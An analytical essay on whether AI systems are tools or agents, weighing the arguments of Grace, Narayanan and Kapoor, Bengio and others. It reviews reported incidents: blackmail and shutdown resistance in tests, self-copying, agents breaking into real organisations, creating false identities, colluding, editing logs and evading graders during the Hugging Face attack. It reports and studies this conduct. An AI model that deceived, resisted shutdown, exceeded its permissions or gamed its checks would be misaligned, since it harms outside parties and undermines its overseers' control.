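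In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions how strongly AI systems will pursue goals. She points out that always choosing the best possible action for a goal requires more computation than any real system could do. Every real system falls somewhere on a spectrum of how strongly it pursues a goal, from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also opens the windows, to one that would build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A robot made of many reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to tidy it. Grace thinks buyers may prefer systems like this, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by surprising means.

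That is a strong objection to the claim that all useful AI will seize resources, but a weaker reason to think that none will. Grace herself says that people may not be very far along the spectrum, yet are enough like single-minded maximisers to be alarming. Customers also pay for agents that can work out how to get past obstacles, which the robot made of reflexes cannot do.

She adds that the danger requires long-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess has no reason to save money for better chess in the future. A system with a short task would likewise try to acquire less, but it would still have a reason to avoid interruption, just as the player would want to stop anyone from tipping over the board before the game ended.

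The most technical criticism is about the claim that "most goals" favour self-protection. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more options open. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

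How often a random goal favours staying on depends on how much the system could do while it is on. Suppose that switching a system off leads to one outcome, leaving it on can lead to any of three others, and its goal gives each of the four a random score between 0 and 1. If the system can choose among the three, the highest-scoring outcome requires staying on three times out of four, but if one of the three is picked at random, staying on has the higher expected score only half the time. Real AI systems don't have random goals. Developers train them for particular purposes, which may make them resist being switched off less than random goals would suggest, or more.

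Engineers can investigate whether a particular AI system chooses actions to reach a goal and whether it can affect its own off switch. Both become more likely as people give agents longer tasks and wider access. Whether most goals would lead a system to seek resources remains disputed, and the stronger claim that nearly all goals would looks doubtful. But someone who gives an agent a long task only needs to know whether the goal of that task would.

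The deepest disagreement is about whether people can reliably build in something that outweighs the advantage of self-preservation. Boudry thinks they can. He says any objective should hold only "until further notice", and he sees no reason why the people in charge could not always keep the power to overrule it. Omohundro also leaves room for a safe design. In the passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he expects AI systems to have a strong drive towards self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise." Boudry and Omohundro could therefore agree that a safe design is possible but disagree about how hard it is to get right.

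A penalty of 0.5 points stops the coffee robot from disabling its switch when the chance of a shutdown is 10%. When the chance is 90%, leaving the switch alone brings only 0.1 points, while disabling it still brings 0.48, so the robot disables it. The robot's designer could fix this by raising the penalty. The developer of an AI model has no such penalty to raise, because the model's behaviour comes from training. A model that accepted every shutdown its developers tried might still have learned a rule that fails in a case they did not try.

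An AI system might also resist a shutdown without working out that survival is useful. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who plead for their lives, hide or fight back, and a model could reproduce that behaviour when someone threatens to replace it. Boudry calls this emulated self-preservation and considers it a real danger. He thinks it could be impossible to tell from the genuine kind by watching what the system does. He would support hard limits on agents that run for a long time without proper safeguards, regardless of whether they really want anything.

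## Whether AI is a tool or an agent

Boudry's hard limits on long-running agents would work only if people could enforce them. According to the tool argument, people can enforce them because they decide what their tools do and can stop them. If so, it hardly matters whether an AI system has goals, because people can always correct it or switch it off.

### Three versions of the argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum, called AI systems "very narrow tools," according to The Robot Report. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told readers to relax about malevolent AI, which he thought was probably centuries away. He suggested that the Roomba had more volition than any other robot of the time. It comes out on schedule, navigates around moved furniture, and circles over a patch of floor until it no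 longer detects the sound of dirt in its suction system. But it does not know that houses or people exist, and it treats a person like any other obstacle. Brooks argued that a malevolent machine could succeed only if it understood the world directly, had hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and understood people well enough to outwit them.

It was fair to describe AI as narrow in 2014, but today's models are not narrow. Dexterous robots are still hard to build, as Brooks expected, but an agent that works through software doesn't need a robotic body.

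Anoush Margaryan, replying to Harari for the Oxford Internet Institute, defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and that monitors and reflects on what it does. She says machines cannot currently do this, so they are tools. She also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, because collaborators need a similar status, including moral responsibility. She may be right that no AI system is an agent in her demanding sense. But engineers use the word more loosely, and her definition doesn't settle who chooses the actions of the systems they call agents. Much of her essay is about what people should do. She says AI should remain firmly under human control and people must not become too dependent on it, a warning that makes sense only if people could lose control.

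In *How to Think of AI as a Normal Technology*, Alberto recommends treating AI as a tool whether or not it is one. He says you would still use your favourite screwdriver to drive screws now, even if a witch were going to bring it to life one day. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to try a chatbot, but it is not evidence that AI is safe.

The most developed version is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to change society a great deal. By "normal" they do not mean harmless. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they mention the harm that chatbots do by flattering users, which surprised most observers.

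They claim that people can control AI without alignment, meaning without first making sure it has the right goals. They write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthroughs. The methods are ordinary, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it behaves oddly, and the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that people can intervene at each of the many steps between a new ability in a laboratory and its effects on the world. Many of the limits on an AI system are also outside it, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, if a bank requires two managers to sign every large payment, a more capable payment program still needs both signatures.

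A microwave oven is safe in much the same way. Engineers put a metal box around the magnetron, so safety doesn't depend on the magnetron having good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger than the remark that AI is just a machine, because they identify what would keep the machine safe. Their argument depends on people building such safeguards and keeping them in place.

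### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Developers turn an AI model into an agent by adding a layer of code, prompts and tools that gives the model a memory and lets it affect its surroundings. *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls this layer a scaffold. For example, someone could ask an agent to free up space on a company's nearly full file server.

1. The scaffold starts a text with the task, followed by a list of the commands the agent may use, such as one that lists files and one that deletes them.
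2. The model predicts how the text continues. Its training made useful commands likely, so it outputs a command to list the largest files.
3. The scaffold recognises the command and runs it on the server.
4. The scaffold adds the result, a list of files, to the end of the text.
5. The model predicts again from the longer text. This time it may output a command to delete a folder of old videos. The cycle repeats until the model outputs that it has finished, or until the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

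The model does nothing but predict text in each round, but by the end the folder is gone. The table compares this process with using a microwave.

| Stage | File-server agent | Microwave oven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the task | A person asks for more space | A person sets two minutes and presses start |
| Choosing an action | The model outputs a command that nobody chose in advance | The designer chose the action years ago |
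| Carrying it out | The scaffold runs the command, with or without asking | The magnetron heats the food |
| Taking in the result | The result affects the next command | Most ovens take in nothing, but some have a steam sensor |
| Repeating | Until the model outputs that it has finished | Until the timer runs out |

If the scaffold waits for approval before running a command, a person still decides on every deletion. Otherwise, the last human decisions were which task to assign and which permissions to grant.

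A defender can reply that pressing start on an oven is also one decision followed by automatic operation, but the person who presses it knows what the oven will do for the next two minutes. Someone who asks an agent to free up space knows the result they want but not which files the agent will delete to get it. An oven with a steam sensor also responds to results, but it can change only how it heats the food, so feedback alone does not explain the difference.

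If a job takes 200 commands and a person needs 15 seconds to approve each one, the approvals take 50 minutes. The company could require approval only before risky commands, such as deletions. This is a good idea, but someone has to decide beforehand which commands are risky. Renaming a folder, for example, can look harmless but make a payroll program fail because it cannot find the old name.

People therefore decide an agent's task and permissions, as the tool argument assumes, but often not the steps it takes to complete the task. The argument also concludes that any harm traces back to what people chose or failed to do. That may still be true, since somebody chose to let the agent run without approval, but identifying who is responsible does not restore a deleted archive.

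Agents can also hand work to other agents, which leaves people further from each action. In May 2026 Google claimed that a few dozen agents had built a computer operating system from a single prompt, at a cost of $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found the claim misleading. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had not clearly defined what counted as human intervention or reported any check on whether the agents copied existing code from the internet. The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and Google's team had added measures against it. Despite these problems, the critics treated the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

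### How long agents work unaided

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the tasks AI agents can complete, mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

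According to the January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using the stricter standard of completing a task 80% of the time.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs, and an agent may finish in one hour what takes a person two days. METR's tasks also tend to be tidier than office work, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.

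The 50% standard is also a low one for most jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 0.5^(t / T)

With a horizon of 16 hours, the agent would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 5 hours, and 99% of tasks that take about 14 minutes. These figures are illustrative, and the 80% horizons METR has measured are often shorter than the model implies.

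An agent can therefore have a good average and still be unreliable. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, which proposes that developers measure reliability separately from average performance because reliability has lagged behind. An unreliable agent is less likely to carry out a long plan against its operators, which is reassuring, but it is more likely to make mistakes with whatever access they have given it.

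### Whether a human supervisor still helps

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that this second claim is true only because of how they define the comparison. If the human side always includes AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people.

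The reply compares this with the history of chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. For years such teams could beat a computer playing alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the person had become useless, because overruling the computer was usually a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where speed gives machines a great advantage, but think many other tasks are different. In forecasting, for example, they believe trained people are close to the limit set by chance. The reply counters with the prediction of protein structures, where nobody knew how far people were from the limit until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90% accuracy. Human methods had stalled at about 40%.

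Defenders could more convincingly argue that a supervisor doesn't have to play better than the computer to stop the game. A bank clerk can block a suspicious transfer without knowing how to run a hedge fund. But supervision becomes difficult when the best actions look strange. If a chess program gives up its queen, a weaker player cannot tell whether the move is brilliant or a mistake. A supervisor can't block every strange move without losing the benefit of the program, or approve them all and still be supervising it.

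An AI system might also persuade the person supervising it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did, cast doubt on that prediction. They do not quite refute it, because giving to charity is not necessarily against the donor's interests.

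Some critics accept half of the view. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026) agrees with them that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its risks are abnormal because new abilities can surprise even its developers. These positions are consistent because the claim about jobs depends on how quickly organisations change, while the claim about safety depends on whether control works. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including the claim that control is enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

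### Proposals to keep AI a tool

If agents are the problem, developers could build only tools. Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he can but only shows them to him, so he can ignore them. Both an agent and a tool would work out which action best achieves some aim, but the agent would then perform it, while the tool would show a person the action, its likely results and the alternatives.

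The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. A tool has to wait for a person, which is a serious handicap in fast work such as trading shares. Gwern also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and what to calculate next. A company with a good tool would therefore be tempted to let it act. For instance, a program that plans routes, which was Karnofsky's own example, is a large part of what a self-driving car needs. Companies have since turned their chatbots into agents, much as Gwern expected.

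In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a middle course, which was to think of advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Each would have a limited task and limited resources, and would stop when the task was done. Together the services could do whatever a general agent could, including developing better AI, without any one system pursuing a long-term goal.

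Some of the most useful AI looks like this. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* praises AlphaFold2 and the weather model WeatherNext 3 as specialised systems in fields where people can measure how well they perform. But somebody has to connect the services. If a delivery company has separate services to forecast demand, plan routes and set prices, an employee can carry the results between them. An AI agent could do this faster, but the company would then have a general agent again, with the services as its tools.

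Bengio and colleagues made a newer proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it or trying to please anyone. One part would produce theories that might account for the data. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

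They suggest using it as a guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent outputs a command to install an update on a hospital's computers. On the theory that the update is genuine, which is 90% likely, the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. On the theory that a criminal has tampered with it, which is 10% likely, the chance is 40%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 4%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the update, while a system that used only the more likely theory would let it through.

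The limit has to be very low for an agent that acts often. If 1,000 actions each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. People could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which command would free up the most space and running that command. Its safety therefore depends partly on how people use it, which is also true of Karnofsky's tools.

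In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea with about $30 million from donors. That is very little compared with what companies spend on agents. But Gwern's economic argument may matter less here, because a company could buy a guardrail without giving up its agents.

### Whether people can always unplug it

A microwave oven stops when someone unplugs it, and many people think the same is true of AI. Live Science's article points out that AI depends on electricity, cooling, special chips, networks and technicians. Without power or cooling, the machine stops in most scenarios. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, add that people mine the metals, build the chip factories and lay the cables. A superintelligent AI could do without people only if machines had taken over all of this work. That would take a long time, partly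 because robots improve more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each major step. Richards and colleagues think extinction caused by AI is possible but extremely unlikely.

They also expect a superintelligent AI to preserve humanity because it would need people, as people need the plants that make oxygen. That would give the AI a reason not to kill everyone, at least for now, but it is a weaker reason to expect people to stay in control. Farmers look after their cows because they need them, and they still control the cows. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI wants nothing, because it assumes that the AI would plan for its own survival.

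Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this reasoning as an argument from checkpoints. In a shortened form it runs:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints, such as people building it, automating the whole economy or giving it access to weapons.
2. At each checkpoint people can step in, and if the AI becomes a threat they can shut it down.
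3. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that the future of AI is in human hands, but they doubt that the later checkpoints would work. By definition, a superintelligent AI would be much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It might break into weapons systems, copy itself and prepare for a shutdown. A sceptic can object that this conclusion follows mostly from the definition, since anything far better than people at everything would presumably be hard to stop. The objection is fair, but a system can be hard to switch off even if it is no cleverer than its operators.

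Switching off an AI system only helps if someone notices the problem in time and knows what to switch off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" (He has since said that AI could be an existential risk, mainly through misuse.) People notice a machine that catches fire. But if an AI agent on a company's file server deletes tax records that nobody opens until April, the company may not find out for months, and unplugging the agent then will not restore them. Knight Capital's staff saw that they were losing money, but they removed the wrong software and made the losses worse.

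The system may also have copies elsewhere. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. A copy needs a computer to run it, and the largest models need expensive chips, so defenders are right that hardware limits how far copies could spread. But many owners have such hardware, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are at most a few months behind the best ones. Each owner can switch off only their own copy. This is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, such as better computer security in hospitals and power grids, to restrictions on AI companies.

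JNS's *The dangers of AI* describes AI as a tool that cannot plot to kill anyone, yet compares its dangers to those of a virus that escapes from a laboratory. The makers of such a virus cannot call it back, even though it plans nothing.

Even when people can switch a system off, doing so may cost too much. Suppose an AI system runs part of an electricity network and shows signs of a serious fault. The operators think there is a 5% chance that the fault is real, in which case it will do £500 million of damage. Switching the system off will certainly cost £50 million. The expected damage is 0.05 × £500 million, or £25 million, so the operators reasonably leave the system on. If they make the same choice after each of ten independent warnings like this, the chance that at least one fault is real is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

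These problems would be worse with a system that had reason to avoid a shutdown, as instrumental convergence suggests some would. The easiest time to act is before anyone builds such a system. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof computer, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, is "don't build one." They reply that people may not recognise a dangerous system in advance, and that every company and country would have to hold back. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to pause for six months, none did. Individual companies have since paused some work after safety problems, which shows that they can stop at checkpoints, but it is easier for one company to stop for a few weeks than for all of them to agree to stop.

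Live Science's article is closer to the critics' view than its title suggests. According to the article, the most worrying systems are those with narrow objectives, the power to act and access to critical infrastructure, which are not necessarily the cleverest, and people should choose carefully what they let such systems control. A hospital that lets an agent manage its operating theatres, for example, would also have to decide whether to keep staff who can draw up the schedule by hand. It would have to pay and train them every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

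## What autonomous AI systems have done

How much control people should give AI agents depends partly on what agents have done without a person approving each step. Critics of comparing AI to ordinary machines can cite a growing number of tests and incidents, but some are much better evidence than others, and the most famous are among the weakest.

### Two popular stories

In 2024 Harari told a television audience how GPT-4 had dealt with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to check that a visitor is human. GPT-4 could not solve the puzzle, so it asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to do it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

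Quanta Magazine compared Harari's story with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to hire someone on TaskRabbit, and had given it an account there, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They dealt with the site on its behalf. When the model lost track of the task halfway through, they reminded it that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. Harari's version closely follows the one OpenAI published, which left out the prompts and the human help.

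GPT-4 made up the vision impairment, a likely excuse for a text predictor to produce because many people who see poorly complain about CAPTCHAs online. The test shows that a model can output a lie that a person then acts on, which makes the second premise of the data argument less reassuring. It gives little evidence about whether AI wants anything, because the researchers supplied the goal and most of the plan.

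Hinton told the other story in a July 2025 lecture. He described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself onto another server, and concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down." Quanta Magazine matched the story to a test by Apollo Research. In the test, a person told the model to advance renewable energy at all costs and said that "nothing else matters". A company email then explained that the firm was replacing the model because the firm no longer shared this goal, and described how the model might copy itself. Apollo had built a mock computer system for the test, so the model never actually copied itself to another server.

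The magazine concludes that the model did not care about the shutdown until a person told it to. This is nearly right, but the researchers told it to care about renewable energy, not survival. The model copied itself as a means to that goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. When Apollo removed the instruction to pursue the goal at all costs, some models still schemed in some of the tests, though less often. Still, the email made copying an obvious next step, so the test doesn't show that a model would think of it without help.

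### Blackmail and shutdown experiments

Researchers at Anthropic ran a more systematic experiment in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at an invented firm. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%.

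The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict with the firm over the models' goal separately. Each was enough on its own to lead some models to blackmail. When neither was present, the models almost never did anything harmful. Telling them not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

The scenario was fictional, and its emails put the affair next to the shutdown and left the model few other options, which made blackmail the obvious next step in the story. The researchers acknowledged this and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also checked whether Claude Opus 4 wrote that the scenario was real or a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was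 just playing along with an obvious game, but it doesn't prove that the model believed the scenario was real, since a model continuing a thriller might also write that the events were real.

If the result carries over to real offices, it counts against the first premise of the no-wants argument, that a thing will act against people only if it wants something. The models threatened Kyle after being given only a goal or a notice that they would be replaced. Boudry's idea that models emulate self-preservation, copied from human writing, would explain this just as well, but Kyle would face the same threat.

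Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether models would resist being shut down. It gave them a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, warned them that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown.

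Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would make finishing impossible, without making clear which mattered more. When the two researchers stated that the shutdown took priority even if problems remained, the models they tested stopped resisting. A person given the original instructions might also have been unsure what to do.

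Palisade replied with a much larger study, of 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Clearer instructions made a big difference, but ambiguity did not explain all of the resistance to shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to, while others hardly ever did. Models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, than when it was in the user's message, although the system prompt should carry more weight. This looks more like a quirk of training than a consistent drive to stay on. The cause matters less to the tool argument, whose second premise is that people can stop a tool they are using. In these tests, asking the model to stop did not always work, although Palisade could still have unplugged the computer.

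### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model has to get into a machine and fetch a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that provided the exercises.

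The incidents involved three models, which behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of these runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. Its reasoning had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
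- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That description fits two of the three incidents. If someone tells a model to attack what it finds in a simulation, and wrongly tells it that it is in one, the model is rather like a tool that a person has pointed in the wrong direction. The description fits the Opus 4.7 incident less well. That incident accounts for four of the six runs, and in all four the model continued after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic has an interest in the milder interpretation, though it also published the details that count against it. It was encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but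 acknowledged that three isolated incidents are too few to establish a trend.

These break-ins bear mostly on the second premise of the tool argument. Nobody at Anthropic or its contractor chose these companies as targets, and nobody knew about the attacks, so nobody stopped them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic was able to stop the models by halting all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, but this was about three months after the first attack, which took place in April.

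### False identities in a British test

That July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that its agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations during a security exercise. AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet, so a false belief about internet access cannot explain these actions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models, and the actions occurred in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

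In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It looked up the volunteers who maintained the project, created several false identities and used them to press one volunteer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

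AISI gives several reasons to interpret these results with caution. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also went outside the exercise in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI could not determine when the agent's reasoning treated the people it was deceiving as real and when it treated them as part of the test.

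Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, so this case counts against the first premise of the no-wants argument more strongly than the story about Kyle does. It also casts doubt on the claim in Communications of the ACM that language models cannot work through a series of sub-goals. The agent researched its targets, invented people, made arguments in their names and covered its tracks, and it failed only because a person at the other end was careful. That failure offers some encouragement to defenders of human oversight, but AISI noted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

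### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did far more damage in the same month. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text, called the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced its usual safeguards for the test and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

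On 8 July some agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. OpenAI later invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on this message board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all of them were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

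Many tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the test's designers had intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the flags without using the intended flaws. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool this grader.

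The AI agents broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how a check in their test worked, so that they could defeat it. OpenAI's technical report states that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

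The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and in the reasoning that METR examined, agents often noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

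One of the few agents that held back decided that the activity was malicious and took no part in it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, although the agents involved were already using a computer they had broken into. METR found between three and six agents that, in their reasoning, considered alerting a person, but none did.

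Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, and there was only weak evidence that they were trying to hide from people. But they often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks. METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden cases.

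AI agents have sometimes volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. An animal fighting for its life would not be expected to do this. One coordinating agent told a volunteer to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag in a way they expected the grader to reject. But an agent with a good chance of passing cancelled its own experiment minutes before handing in its work, because the risk to its task was too high.

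That agent's choice fits a functional goal of passing the test, where staying in operation was only a means to that end. The volunteers' behaviour is harder to explain this way, because helping the others often did nothing for their own tasks. OpenAI thinks the cooperation began as a side effect of training in which agents work together. If so, trained behaviour again spread beyond the situations its developers had in mind.

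The investigators' account of the agents' motives is less certain than the break-in itself, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. OpenAI also chose the period they studied and could remove confidential details from their report.

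### Human error and the choice of target

Defenders of the comparison can describe the attack as human error with a powerful tool. OpenAI told agents to hack, reduced the safeguards, gave them unsolvable tasks and let many of them run for days. It also had plenty of warning. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the message board the agents were then using, and according to OpenAI the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed the service they were using. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

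Training was also part of the cause. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced them. On this view, the agents did what their developers had accidentally trained them to do. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

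Boudry similarly argues that the attacker had no interest in its own existence apart from the task, and that there is no evidence that it resisted a shutdown. He also wrote, before the August reports came out, that when Hugging Face's security team intervened, "that was the end of it." This turned out to be wrong. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when OpenAI detected them and began stopping the tests.

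His main point has better support. METR describes no agent that fought a shutdown, and some agents that lost their access decided to wait. But they had little opportunity to resist, because nobody gave them notice, whereas Palisade's models received a warning. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. The lack of resistance in July is therefore weak evidence about what such agents would do if they knew a shutdown was coming.

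Critics of the comparison stress that the agents chose a target nobody had assigned. OpenAI itself writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed," and according to the security news site CyberScoop, it concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security. Human error explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why they went there. A microwave oven with a broken door may burn someone through human error, but it would not break into another company to find out how its safety test is marked.

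Both descriptions are true, and they affect different parts of the tool argument. The attack is largely consistent with the argument's last step, that harm traces back to what people chose or failed to do. The second premise claims that the people who use a tool decide what it does and that they can stop it. The first claim was false of these agents, because OpenAI chose the task and the permissions but the agents chose the victim. The second was eventually true, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until 11 days after the first messages on the new board. Its earlier repair had failed because the people in charge of it had not understood what the agents were doing.

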